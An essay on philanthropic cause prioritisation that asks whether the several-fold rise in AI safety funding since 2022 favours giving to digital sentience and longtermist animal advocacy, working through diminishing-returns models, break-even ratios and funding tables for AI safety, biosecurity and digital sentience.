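# Does the growth of AI safety funding favour moral circle work? Diminishing returns and the value of the next dollar

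## The comparison and the terms it uses

Philanthropists who hope to improve the long-term future fund several fields. One of the largest is AI safety, which aims to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Its funding has grown several-fold since 2022, while work on the moral standing of animals and possible digital minds remains small by comparison. Part of the case for giving the next dollar to those smaller fields rests on diminishing returns, the tendency of each additional dollar in a field to do less good than the last.

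A donor who cares about the far future and has another million dollars to give could choose AI safety, biosecurity, digital sentience work or longtermist animal advocacy. Other donors will keep giving whatever she does, so she needs to estimate how much good her million would add to theirs. She does not need to decide which field matters most or which has achieved the most so far.

### What the four fields do

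AI safety includes technical research, policy and field-building (recruiting and training people and setting up places for them to work). Much of the technical research concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system behave as its designers intend. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, recently gave an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, establish an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

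Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and contain dangerous outbreaks, whether they come from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack. Donors focused on the far future care most about pandemics severe enough to threaten civilisation. A typical project is to sequence the genetic material in a city's wastewater every week to detect unfamiliar pathogens before hospitals notice a cluster of patients.

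People who work on digital sentience ask whether AI systems could have experiences or interests, and how to treat them if so. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2026), a call for grant applications in this field, warns that society might deny moral status to systems that have it, or grant it to systems that do not and harm humans in the process. In one project, described in *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*, the nonprofit Eleos AI Research works with the AI developer Anthropic to interview its language model, Claude, about its preferences, well-being and consciousness. The article suggests this may be like a pastry chef asking a croissant if it is flaky, since developers train such models to give fitting answers. Findings from Eleos went into the welfare assessment in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which reports the company's tests of that model.

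Longtermist animal advocates choose projects for their expected effect on sentient beings in the far future. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Longtermism and animal advocacy* distinguishes this from ordinary animal advocacy by giving less weight to winning a welfare reform in 2025 instead of 2030, and more to whether concern for animals lasts. On this view, advocates should avoid provoking a lasting backlash and should argue against speciesism (giving a being's interests less weight because of its species) rather than promote veganism. Sentient Futures, which offers a session on the subject, also raises a possible shift towards wild animal welfare. In one longtermist project, the think tank Sentience Institute studied the British antislavery movement to learn how campaigners won moral concern for people whom the law had treated as property.

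Digital sentience work and longtermist animal advocacy both count as moral circle work, meaning research and advocacy intended to extend moral concern to beings whom most people now disregard. The image of the circle comes from Peter Singer's 1981 book *The Expanding Circle*. It can mislead because, as *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* points out, no single measure of distance ranks all classes of beings from near to far, and greater concern for one group may do little for another. The Center for Reducing Suffering acknowledges that concern for animals may not carry over to artificial minds. The label also fits digital sentience work only loosely, because Longview Philanthropy prefers open-minded research to advocacy, and such research could show that a given AI system has no interests. The donor should therefore assess the two fields separately, even where an argument groups them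 together.

### Marginal and average value

Suppose a house has three smoke alarms. The one outside the bedrooms lowers the household's yearly risk of a fatal fire by 50 in a million, the one in the kitchen by 20, and the one in the cellar by 5, so the average value of an alarm is a reduction of 25 in a million. A fourth alarm would have to go somewhere less useful than the cellar, so it would lower the risk by less than 5 in a million. That is the marginal value of an alarm, the value of adding one more. A neighbour with a similar house and no alarms would gain at least ten times as much from the same alarm.

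Charitable fields can work the same way. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, published by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of mass immunisation of children. Immunisation is an extremely effective way to improve health, but governments and several major foundations already pursue it vigorously, so it is less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor. People take the best opportunities first. A new donor therefore needs to know what is still undone and what it would cost, while an excellent record only shows the average value of the money already spent.

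### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody can observe the marginal value of a dollar whose effects lie centuries away, so donors break the estimate into parts. Coefficient Giving first devised the usual scheme, and 80,000 Hours developed it further. Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling its resources would be expected to solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem receives now. With suitable definitions, multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar.

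According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis and receives roughly a hundred times as much research money each year, or about twelve times as much per death. Cancer is therefore the more important problem, but tuberculosis is more neglected, and a donor can't decide where to give from either fact alone. Coefficient Giving now puts significantly more weight on importance than it once did, and somewhat less on tractability, which it finds hard to judge over the medium term. It has noticed that the first dollars in a truly neglected field can go especially far, but it also funds crowded fields when the problem is important enough.

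Neglectedness is the easiest of the three to measure, and perhaps also to misuse. 80,000 Hours treats it as a good sign only when others avoid the problem for bad reasons, such as not valuing the beings who would benefit. That may well be true of digital minds. But a field can also be small because capable people judged the problem too hard, which is partly why so few researchers work on the causes of ageing. A narrowly defined problem also tends to look more neglected than a broad one.

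Neglectedness and tractability can also favour different causes. In *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, Birnbaum (2026) guessed that fewer than 50 people work full-time on digital minds, compared with a few thousand in AI safety, but judged progress on digital minds harder to achieve. Researchers have no reliable indicator of consciousness in an AI system and little idea which of its states would be good or bad for it, so they struggle to say which interventions would help.

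### Anthis's case for the moral circle

Jacy Reese Anthis tentatively argued in a 2018 essay that people who want to improve the far future should favour moral circle expansion over AI alignment. His two main reasons were that the far future may not be good in expectation and that moral circle work is highly neglected. Anthis had co-founded Sentience Institute, so he was arguing for his own line of work. He knew that such judgments rest largely on intuition, and he listed the biases that might push a reader either way.

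A good outcome "in expectation" is one that is good on average, with each possible future weighted by its probability. Preventing extinction is worth only as much as the future it preserves, and Anthis thought the value of that future was close to zero in expectation. He saw a significant chance, 5 to 30 per cent by intuition alone, that moral concern would never reach all sentient beings. He also thought it likely that powerful beings would go on using weaker ones for labour, experiments or recreation. If very bad futures roughly cancel very good ones, preventing extinction achieves little, while improving how future beings treat one another could still achieve a great deal. Some people reply that a surviving civilisation could study the matter before deciding whether to expand. Anthis answered that this assumes the very point in dispute, that the civilisation would choose well.

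Anthis based his claim about neglect on the number of organisations in the effective altruism community, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. He knew of only one explicitly committed to moral circle expansion, his own, while numerous groups worked on alignment. The difference in funding was far less clear. He cited an estimate of about $6.6 million for all alignment work in 2016, and a combined budget of around $7.5 million for a leading evaluator of animal charities and the charities it recommended. Moral circle work was the better funded field if those charities count as part of it, but it had barely begun if only work with an explicit far-future aim counts.

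That count is now badly out of date. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, more than fifty times the old estimate for alignment, though the categories do not match exactly. Interest in moral circle work has grown too. *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, which announced a consortium of funders in 2025, described an area that had long been "seriously overlooked" and was now drawing interest, and Longview Philanthropy notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired people to work on it. Anyone who relies on the claim about neglect today needs new figures for both fields. The claim about the value of the future does not depend on budgets, and a donor who rejects Anthis's pessimism can still ask whether AI safety has reached diminishing returns.

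Anthis thought tractability was the strongest argument against his position, because he guessed that technical research is generally easier than social change. He also noted that a newcomer can be more useful in a bigger field. An AI researcher could get a job at an existing safety organisation and be heard by AI developers, while a moral circle researcher had no such path.

A reader went further in a comment on the essay, arguing that developers with narrow sympathies might still build a system that learns better values than their own, and that an arms race or a technical mistake might cause developers with wide sympathies to fail. The reader suggested that a petting zoo at DeepMind looked more promising than abolishing factory farming as a way to influence the people who build AI. Anthis defended the focus on farmed animals because, like the victims in the futures he feared, they are sentient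 beings in vast numbers whom most of society ignores. Money given to animal advocacy in general may therefore do little for the far-future aim that attracted the donor to the field.

### From funding totals to a recommendation

The growth in safety budgets invites a shorter argument, which leaves aside how good the future will be:

1. Funding for AI safety has risen several-fold.
2. Returns diminish as a field receives more money.
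3. So the marginal value of AI safety funding has fallen.
4. Moral circle work has stayed small.
5. So the next dollar does more good in moral circle work than in AI safety.

The rise in safety funding is the easiest part to check, but the money has to be counted consistently. Grant announcements record commitments, some of which cover several years. For example, Coefficient Giving recently renewed its support for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for three years. A year's commitments can therefore be much larger than the field's spending that year. Biosecurity funding has grown too, so if growth counts against AI safety, it also counts to some degree against biosecurity.

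The claim about diminishing returns needs evidence on how returns change with extra funding at each field's current size. 80,000 Hours says returns usually diminish across whole problem areas, but that they might increase at very small scales. A field with a few dozen full-time workers could conceivably be that small, in which case a single gift might achieve little on its own but much more as part of a larger programme.

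Even with diminishing returns, a larger budget lowers the value of the next dollar only if the opportunities stayed much the same while the money arrived. If the owners of the house with three alarms build a new wing and heat it with a wood stove, their fourth alarm may be worth more than their third. Likewise, if AI has become more dangerous since 2022, or if researchers have found projects that nobody could have run then, the next safety dollar may do more good than earlier ones did. The relevant evidence is about the projects that new money would fund. Coefficient Giving says that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. That is a funder's judgment of an area it has chosen to expand, and it suggests a shortage of people as much as of money.

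To measure how small moral circle work is, the donor needs to count staff as well as dollars and decide whom to include. Including ordinary farmed-animal charities, or AI company employees who study the welfare of their companies' models, would increase the total. She also needs to know why the field is small, because its size would be a reason to give if it came from a lack of concern for animals and digital minds, but not if it came from a lack of workable projects.

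The final step compares the value of a dollar in two fields, but the earlier steps show at most that its value has changed in one of them. Suppose a dollar spent on AI safety did 100 units of good in 2022 and does 20 now. It has lost four-fifths of its value, but it still does more good than a dollar spent on digital sentience if that dollar does 10 units. If the digital sentience dollar does 30, the donor should switch. She can't work out which case she is in from budget totals alone. She also needs estimates of importance and tractability for both fields, and some assurance that people in the smaller field could spend another million dollars well.

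## How returns to funding fall, and when that favours a smaller field

A safety dollar that did 100 units of good in 2022 might do 20 units now, or it might do 60. The answer depends on how much funding has grown and on the shape of the returns curve, the relation between a field's funding and the good it does. One simple formula covers many possible shapes:

marginal value = k · x^(−η)

Here x is the field's funding, η (eta) sets how fast returns fall as funding grows, and k combines the field's importance and tractability. If η is 0, returns do not fall. If two fields have the same η and the same funding, the next dollar does twice as much good in the one with twice the k.

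When η is 1, marginal value is k/x, so doubling a field's funding halves the value of the next dollar. The total good done is k times the natural logarithm of x, plus a constant, which is why this case is called logarithmic returns. Every doubling does the same amount of good, so growth from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as growth from $500 million to $1 billion. When η is 0.5, total good rises with the square root of funding, and a doubling lowers marginal value by only 29 per cent.

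The forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* connects η to the supply of projects. Suppose a funder pays for the best projects first and then halves the standard a project must meet. If this doubles the total she can spend, η is 1. If it quadruples the total, η is 0.5, and if it multiplies the total by sixteen, η is 0.25. A low η therefore means that many slightly worse projects are still unfunded. A comment on the post suggests that research funding may have a low η, because a funder who advertises can find plenty of mediocre research to pay for.

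### The curve behind the three-factor formula

80,000 Hours defines importance, tractability and neglectedness as ratios whose product is the good done per extra dollar, whatever the shape of the returns curve. Neglectedness, for instance, is the percentage increase in resources from one more dollar.

Assigning numbers to the three factors introduces an assumption about the shape of the curve. A dollar is a smaller percentage of a bigger budget, so neglectedness is proportional to 1/x. If importance and tractability stay the same as the budget grows, the product is a constant divided by x, which is the formula above with η = 1. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* traces the assumption that they stay the same to "Prospecting for Gold", a talk by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. Anyone who scores a field's tractability once and then updates only its budget has assumed logarithmic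 returns, perhaps without noticing.

With any other η, tractability changes with the size of the field. At η = 0.5, for example, doubling a field's resources solves twice as much of its problem if the field starts out four times as large. A donor who believes that returns fall slowly can still use the three factors, but she must give a field a higher tractability score the larger it is.

### Where the logarithmic rule comes from

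In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that areas with many dissimilar problems tend to have logarithmic returns over a reasonable range of funding. He mainly had research in mind, but thought lobbying for a set of related policies might behave the same way. He called it a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, meaning a good first approximation.

Part of Cotton-Barratt's argument is a model for one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, where nobody knows even roughly how much work remains. Suppose a problem could cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion to solve, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain the true cost. Spending the first $10 million gives a 25 per cent chance of success. Raising that chance to 50 per cent takes another $90 million, and raising it to 75 per cent takes a further $900 million.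 Expected returns are therefore logarithmic, although the solution may arrive all at once.

The same pattern can appear in a field with many problems. Suppose ten problems cost $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each, and all the solutions are equally useful. Researchers who start with the cheapest get ten solutions for $10 million, ten more for $100 million and the last ten for $1 billion. Cotton-Barratt needed three assumptions for this result: the difficulty of the problems varies over several orders of magnitude, harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable, and no single solution is worth far more than all the others.

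Researchers rarely know in advance which problems are easy to solve, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field that divides its money equally among all its unsolved problems. The field had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before. When funding doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, marginal value fell by a factor of about 1.4, which corresponds to an η of roughly 0.5. With 200 such problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the halving that logarithmic returns would give. Cotton-Barratt was sceptical of the gentler decline because it arises when the model field runs short of problems, whereas in real research more work usually raises more questions.

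The evidence for logarithmic returns comes mostly from long-established fields. If funding grows exponentially and returns are logarithmic, output should rise in a straight line. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher described this pattern in 1978 in science, where researchers made first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt added the example of new drug approvals in the United States, which have also risen roughly in a straight line despite exponentially growing spending. He also pointed to the roughly logarithmic relation between what people consume and their quality of life.

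These cases make it likely that returns fall substantially as a field grows, but they are weaker evidence for an exact value of η. A count of discoveries or drugs treats each one as equally valuable, and Cotton-Barratt accepted that drug approvals may have failed to speed up partly for reasons unrelated to how many easy discoveries were left. None of his examples comes from AI safety or moral advocacy. He also cited Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors rises with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, and with the square root of the total in new ones. That would mean an η of 0.5 for new fields if the number of first-rate contributors is a fair measure of progress, but Cotton-Barratt was unsure that it is.

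Funders have also used different values of η. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Coefficient Giving, under its former name, used an η of 0.375 in 2021 to model returns to money given through GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. Coefficient Giving later wrote that it treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) warns that returns often fall less steeply than people think, and less steeply than they would if each charity had a fixed funding gap. AI safety and digital sentience work are both young by the standards of the sciences, so a donor should try both η = 0.5 and η = 1 before drawing a conclusion.

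### What sixfold growth does to the comparison

Suppose funding rises sixfold in a large field and triples in a small one, while k stays the same in both. The table shows the next dollar's value in each field as a share of its value before the increase.

| η | Large field, after sixfold growth | Small field, after tripling | Small field's relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% | 2.0 times |
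| 0.5 | 41% | 58% | 1.4 times |
| 0.25 | 64% | 76% | 1.2 times |

The last column is the one that matters for choosing between the fields. Under logarithmic returns, the sixfold rise in safety funding would have made the small field six times as attractive relative to safety as it was before, if the small field had not grown. Because the small field's funding tripled, its relative gain is only twofold. If returns fall more slowly than logarithmically, the gain is smaller still.

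A twofold gain changes the decision if a dollar in the large field used to do 1.5 times as much good as a dollar in the small one, but not if it used to do 5 times as much.

The two fields may also have different curves. If the large field has logarithmic returns and the small one has an η of 0.5, as Wagner-Döbler's results for mature and new fields would suggest, the small field's relative gain is about 3.5-fold. But if new dangers or better projects doubled the large field's k while its funding grew, the twofold gain in the first row would disappear.

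### When the next dollar does more good in the small field

The present size of the two fields matters as well as their growth. Suppose, for illustration, that a large field receives $1,000 million and a small one receives $5 million, and that both have logarithmic returns. The next dollar does k/1,000 units of good in the large field and k/5 in the small one, where each field has its own k. It therefore does more good in the small field unless the large field's k is at least 200 times the small field's. This break-even ratio equals the ratio of the two budgets.

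Two hundred is a high threshold, but it is within the range people use when comparing causes. Someone who thinks the large field's problem is 20 times as important and 10 times as tractable has reached it. On the 80,000 Hours scales, importance varies by eight orders of magnitude and tractability by four, while *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* puts the practical range of tractability at two to three orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt expected tractability to vary even less among problems that people could plausibly solve and that might turn out to be easy. If he is right, a 200-fold difference in k would have to come mostly from importance, or from serious doubt that anyone can solve the smaller field's problem.

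The threshold also depends heavily on η, because it is the ratio of the budgets raised to the power η. With the same two budgets, it falls from 200 at η = 1 to about 14 at η = 0.5 and to less than 4 at η = 0.25. The choice of η can change a recommendation. 80,000 Hours adds two points to a problem's score for every tenfold difference in a factor. It is reasonably confident in a recommendation when one problem leads another by at least four points, and regards a lead of three or less as a close call. On that scale, a 200-fold difference in funding gives the small field a lead of 4.6 points for neglectedness alone, but only 2.3 points if η = 0.5.

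A small field's advantage also shrinks quickly as money arrives. Suppose funders move $50 million from the large field to the small one, again with logarithmic returns. The budgets are now $950 million and $55 million, and the break-even ratio has dropped from 200 to about 17. The last dollar moved does only 9 per cent as much good in the small field as the first dollar did. Averaged over the whole $50 million, a dollar does 24 per cent as much good as the first:

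average ÷ first = ln(55/5) ÷ (50/5) = 2.40 ÷ 10 = 0.24

The whole transfer does more good than harm only if the large field's k is less than about 47 times the small field's. If that k is 100 times as large, the first dollar moved does twice as much good as it would have in the large field, but over the whole transfer the large field loses about twice as much good as the small one gains.

This problem barely affects a donor giving $1 million. Her gift would raise the small field's budget from $5 million to $6 million, and its average dollar would do 91 per cent as much good as the first. The break-even ratio for the whole gift is about 182. A calculation that justifies her gift may therefore not justify a large foundation moving $50 million.

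### The best split of a fixed budget

A funder who controlled both budgets could keep moving money until the next dollar did equal good in either field. If it did more good in one of them, she could improve the result by moving another dollar there. Under logarithmic returns she should stop when

k₁/x₁ = k₂/x₂

which means that the two budgets should stand in the same ratio as the two values of k. The same holds for any number of fields: each should get a share of the money equal to its share of the total k. A field with 2 per cent of the total k should receive 2 per cent of the budget.

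Suppose the large field's k is 50 times the small field's, and the combined budget is still $1,005 million. The small field should receive about $20 million, four times what it has now, and the large field should keep the remaining 98 per cent. In this case the small field is badly underfunded, even though nearly all the money belongs in the large one.

If returns fall more slowly, the best split favours the field with the higher k even more strongly, because each field's share is proportional to k raised to the power 1/η. At η = 0.5, a field with 50 times the k should receive 2,500 times as much money. The small field should then get only about $400,000 of the same budget, so its current $5 million would be too much.

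The donor with a million dollars should give all of it to whichever field is furthest below its proper share, as long as her gift does not take the field past that share. She does not need to divide the gift in these proportions, because other people have already supplied nearly all the money. With logarithmic returns and a 50-fold difference in k, she should choose the small field and stop recommending it to others once its budget approaches $20 million.

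### Very small fields and the S-shaped curve

The formula cannot hold all the way down to zero funding. A reader of *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* pointed out that it would give the first project infinite value if η is 1 or more. Some real fields also start slowly, with low returns to the first funding.

In a post criticising the routine use of neglectedness, Feng argues that most real activities have an S-shaped returns curve. Returns are low in an initial lag phase, rise during a growth phase and fall as the activity matures. A large upfront cost would be enough to produce the slow start. The following made-up figures have this shape.

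| Total funding | Total good done | Good per extra million since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | – |
| $5 million | 6 | 1.2 |
| $10 million | 20 | 2.8 |
| $20 million | 50 | 3.0 |
| $40 million | 80 | 1.5 |
| $80 million | 94 | 0.35 |

Suppose a large field offers 2 units of good for every extra million dollars. A funder who gives the new field its first $5 million gets 6 units, but the same money would get her 10 in the large field. If she gives the new field $20 million in total, she gets 50 units, compared with 40 in the large field. If she judged the new field by its first few million dollars, she would reject it, even though a bigger commitment would have been worthwhile.

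The curve also weakens the case for choosing a field just because it is tiny. In the table, the next million does more good in a field that already has $10 million than in one with no funding. With logarithmic returns, the reverse would be true. Once funding passes about $20 million in this example, returns fall again and the earlier reasoning about diminishing returns applies.

Funding alone does not show where a field is on such a curve. Feng puts solar power at the start of its growth phase, although global investment in renewable energy, most of it in solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025. Plant-based and cultivated meat have attracted more than $2 billion in public money, but Feng places them in an even earlier phase, where producers are still learning how to expand. In both industries, larger factories and longer experience reduce costs, so they may not be good comparisons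 for philosophical research on AI consciousness or a campaign against speciesism.

80,000 Hours is less convinced that whole problem areas have a slow start. It thinks increasing returns are more common within single organisations, and that the first work on a problem has extra value because it shows whether the problem is worth pursuing. Cotton-Barratt expected returns at the very beginning of a field to be better than the logarithmic rule suggests. A donor therefore can't tell from a field's small size alone whether it is on the steep or the flat part of the curve. She would have to look at what the field's next projects need before they can produce anything useful.

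### A year's spending and everything spent so far

All these calculations need a figure for x. It could be the flow of money in a year, which 80,000 Hours uses to score neglectedness, or the stock of everything spent on the problem so far. The two can give very different answers after a sudden rise in funding.

Suppose a field spent $100 million a year for ten years and then began to spend $600 million a year. Its annual flow has risen sixfold, so with η = 1 the next dollar is worth 17 per cent of what it was. If we instead use the stock of cumulative spending, which rises from $1,000 million to $1,600 million in the first year at the new level, the next dollar is still worth 63 per cent of its earlier value. After five years, when the stock has reached $4,000 million, it is worth 25 per cent.

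In Cotton-Barratt's models of research, the value of extra funding depends on the stock of past spending, because old results remain useful. Once someone has spent $1 million solving a problem, it stays solved, and the next researcher has to turn to a harder one. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt 2014) gives the benefit of an extra dollar from a problem's only funder as kB/z, where z is the total spent so far, B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, and k measures tractability.

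Annual spending matters when others will keep funding the work. If a field will solve its problem in a year when it spends $500 million, an extra dollar now brings the solution forward by one five-hundred-millionth of a year. Cotton-Barratt derived an approximate formula in which current annual spending replaces the stock, assuming that other funders would not change their plans in response to the extra dollar and that their spending would keep growing at a steady rate.

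He illustrated it with nuclear fusion. He assumed annual spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1,000 billion for each year that fusion arrives sooner, and a 50 per cent chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. Dividing the benefit by annual spending gives $200 per dollar. Multiplying by 0.5 and dividing by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, then gives about $22 of expected benefit for each extra dollar. The figure is no more reliable than these guesses, but the example shows how annual spending can be the right measure even for a problem that needs solving only once.

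If a field's annual spending has grown at a steady rate for a long time, its total spending to date (stock) is a fixed multiple of its current annual spending (flow). The multiple is about eleven for growth of 10 per cent a year and about three for 50 per cent. Two fields that have grown at the same rate therefore have the same ratio in stock as in flow, but if the larger field has grown much faster, its lead is smaller in stock. In the earlier example, suppose the $1,000 million field has grown by 50 per cent a year and the $5 million field by 10 per cent. Their stocks are then about $3,000 million and $55 million, so the break-even ratio is about 55 instead of 200.

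The better measure depends on what limits the work. If researchers are using up a fixed list of problems and their results last, a donor should give more weight to the stock. If a field can use only so much money each year, perhaps because it can train only so many people, a sudden rise in annual spending will lower returns more than the stock suggests. Some work also loses its value over time. A safety technique may stop working on newer AI systems, and a change in public attitudes may fade after a campaign ends. Only part of the old spending then still counts, so x should be smaller than the historical total. A chart of annual grants doesn't show how much smaller, so a donor who has seen nothing else should try the calculation with both figures.

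## How much money each field has received since 2022

Philanthropists gave AI safety about $80 million in 2023 and between $350 million and $570 million in 2025. For 2026, funders expect to give between $1 billion and $1.9 billion. Biosecurity funding has grown about as fast, but from a much lower level. Digital sentience work received perhaps a few million dollars in 2025. Nobody has published a total for longtermist animal advocacy.

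The ranges for AI safety are wide because people count different things. The lower figures for 2025 and 2026 come from Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, and cover only its own commitments to technical research, security and field-building. The higher figures are totals of what thirteen funders gave or expect to give, as listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, which runs a platform for funding individual projects, is one of the thirteen. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) estimates that about 10 per cent of Coefficient Giving's money went to animal welfare as a whole in 2025, which gives a rough figure for that field.

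All figures in the table are in millions of dollars. A dash marks a year with no usable figure.

| Field | What the figure covers | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Largest grantmakers of the time | 32 (FTX Future Fund only) | 80 | – | – | – |
| AI safety | Coefficient Giving: technical work, security, field-building | – | – | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected |
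| AI safety | Thirteen funders listed by Manifund, with some double counting | – | – | – | 566 | 1,852 expected |
| Biosecurity | Coefficient Giving only | – | – | 30 | 65 | over 150 by September |
| Digital sentience | Whole field, a rough guess by Birnbaum | – | – | – | low millions | – |
| Longtermist animal advocacy | No published total | – | – | – | – | – |
| All animal welfare | Coefficient Giving only, from the share given by Moore | – | – | – | about 100 | – |

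### The FTX collapse and the years before 2025

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. By August it had awarded about $32 million in grants to AI safety. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, the fund closed the same month, and many recipients of donations made after 11 August had to return the money. The fund may not have paid every grant in full, so AI safety may have received less than $32 million.

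The three largest remaining grantmakers gave AI safety about $80 million between them in 2023. Coefficient Giving gave $46 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $4 million. The FTX fund had given about 40 per cent as much as the three combined in roughly six months the year before.

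Funding seems to have been slow to recover. Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) compiles grants by the main funders in the effective altruism community. One of its readers compared 2024 with 2022 and found that longtermist grants, mostly for AI safety and biosecurity, were down 13 per cent after inflation, and animal welfare grants were down 23 per cent. Jacco later added some missing funders and withdrew an earlier conclusion that effective altruism funding as a whole was falling. But the additions cover only recent years, so they don't allow a better comparison with 2022.

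If that comparison is roughly right, most of the growth in AI safety funding since 2022 came in 2025 and 2026. The $46 million that Coefficient Giving gave in 2023 can't be compared directly with its $168 million for 2024, because the 2023 figure comes from public grant records for AI safety alone, while the 2024 figure is the funder's own total for a wider set of work. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) also reports a figure of $46 million, but that is what its technical AI safety team gave in 2024.

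### The rise in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety doubled in 2025 and should roughly triple in 2026, to about six times their 2024 level. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, its chief executive had written that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping to create organisations that could use more money later.

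Technical research accounts for less than half of the 2025 total. Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on it that year across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024.

Manifund attributes 72 per cent of the 2025 money on its list to Coefficient Giving. The next largest funders are Longview Philanthropy ($60 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($35 million), the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic ($30 million) and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (about $15 million), which pools money for urgent projects. Coefficient Giving also accounted for most of that year's growth. Moore estimates that work on global catastrophic risks, including AI and pandemics, rose from about 20 per cent of the money moved by effective giving organisations in 2024 to about 30 per cent in 2025. Excluding Coefficient Giving, the share fell from about 20 to about 10 per cent, although Moore lacked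 good figures for Macroscopic and some other AI funders.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving was roughly flat over the same period. Manifund lists the fund's totals as $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. Of the $34.2 million the fund recommended in its 2025 round, $28.2 million to $30.6 million went to AI, depending on how one classifies organisations that do several kinds of work, and $2.3 million to $2.9 million went to biosecurity. That breakdown has no separate category for animals or digital minds, but everything outside AI, biosecurity and other catastrophic risks came to only about $2 million, so the fund can't have given much to animal advocacy.

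In 2026 the fund's total rose to $64 million. Almost all of the increase came from Dustin Moskovitz, who gave $29 million to the main round, while Tallinn gave $34 million. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, also provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, so the donors are a less varied group than the list of funders suggests.

Much of the $1.85 billion for 2026 is planned funding. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, to give $250 million. In June the foundation was finalising just over $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, a programme that includes biological threats and the effects of AI on young people. By November it had not published a list of recipients. The $200 million figure for Longview Philanthropy comes from a recruitment page that it has since removed. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for everything it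 funds. Astralis, a foundation that works mainly in Europe and Asia, had mobilised $60 million of its expected $100 million by August.

A cautious estimate for 2026 is about $1.5 billion, still more than two and a half times the 2025 total. This estimate holds Longview and Macroscopic at their 2025 levels, includes $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation and $60 million for Astralis, and keeps the other 2026 figures unchanged. Some of the growth comes from gaps in the 2025 data, because Manifund has no figure that year for Astralis, which spent more than $30 million in its first eighteen months.

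Biosecurity has depended on the same large funder, Coefficient Giving, which raised its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and had passed $150 million by September 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants would add $2 million to $3 million, and Moore estimates grants from Sentinel Bio, a specialist grantmaker, at $5 million to $10 million. Philanthropic biosecurity funding in 2025 was therefore probably around $75 million, or a little less if some of Sentinel Bio's money came from Coefficient Giving.

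### Digital sentience

In January 2026 Birnbaum had the impression that funding for work on digital minds was probably in the low millions of dollars. That fits his guess that fewer than 50 people work on it full-time. Employing 50 people at $100,000 each would cost $5 million a year, though universities and AI companies pay some of them.

The funders' publications don't give a better total. Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund launched the Digital Sentience Consortium in May 2025 (*Digital sentience funding opportunities*). The Digital Minds Newsletter describes it as the first large-scale call for funding applications specifically on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. The funders have not published the sum they awarded. Longview's *Digital Sentience Fund* mentions only the projects that had passed its checks but still lacked money after the round closed,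 which came to about $2.5 million.

Macroscopic gave around $30 million in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page. The page lists three priorities: AI welfare, conflict between AI systems, and deliberate misuse of AI. Nobody outside the organisation knows how the money is divided among them. Manifund counts the whole $30 million as AI safety funding, so the AI safety total may include a good deal of digital sentience money. If $10 million went to AI welfare, counting it as digital sentience funding instead would lower the AI safety total by less than 2 per cent but more than triple a digital sentience total of $4 million.

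The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has handed its digital sentience work to the Astera Institute, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. Astera also plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade, or about $60 million a year, on neuroscience, including how the brain produces conscious experience. Most of this does not belong in a total for work on AI systems, because the programme studies brains and also covers cognition and intelligence. The programme would be far larger than everything else in the field, and including it could make digital sentience appear about as well funded as biosecurity in 2025.

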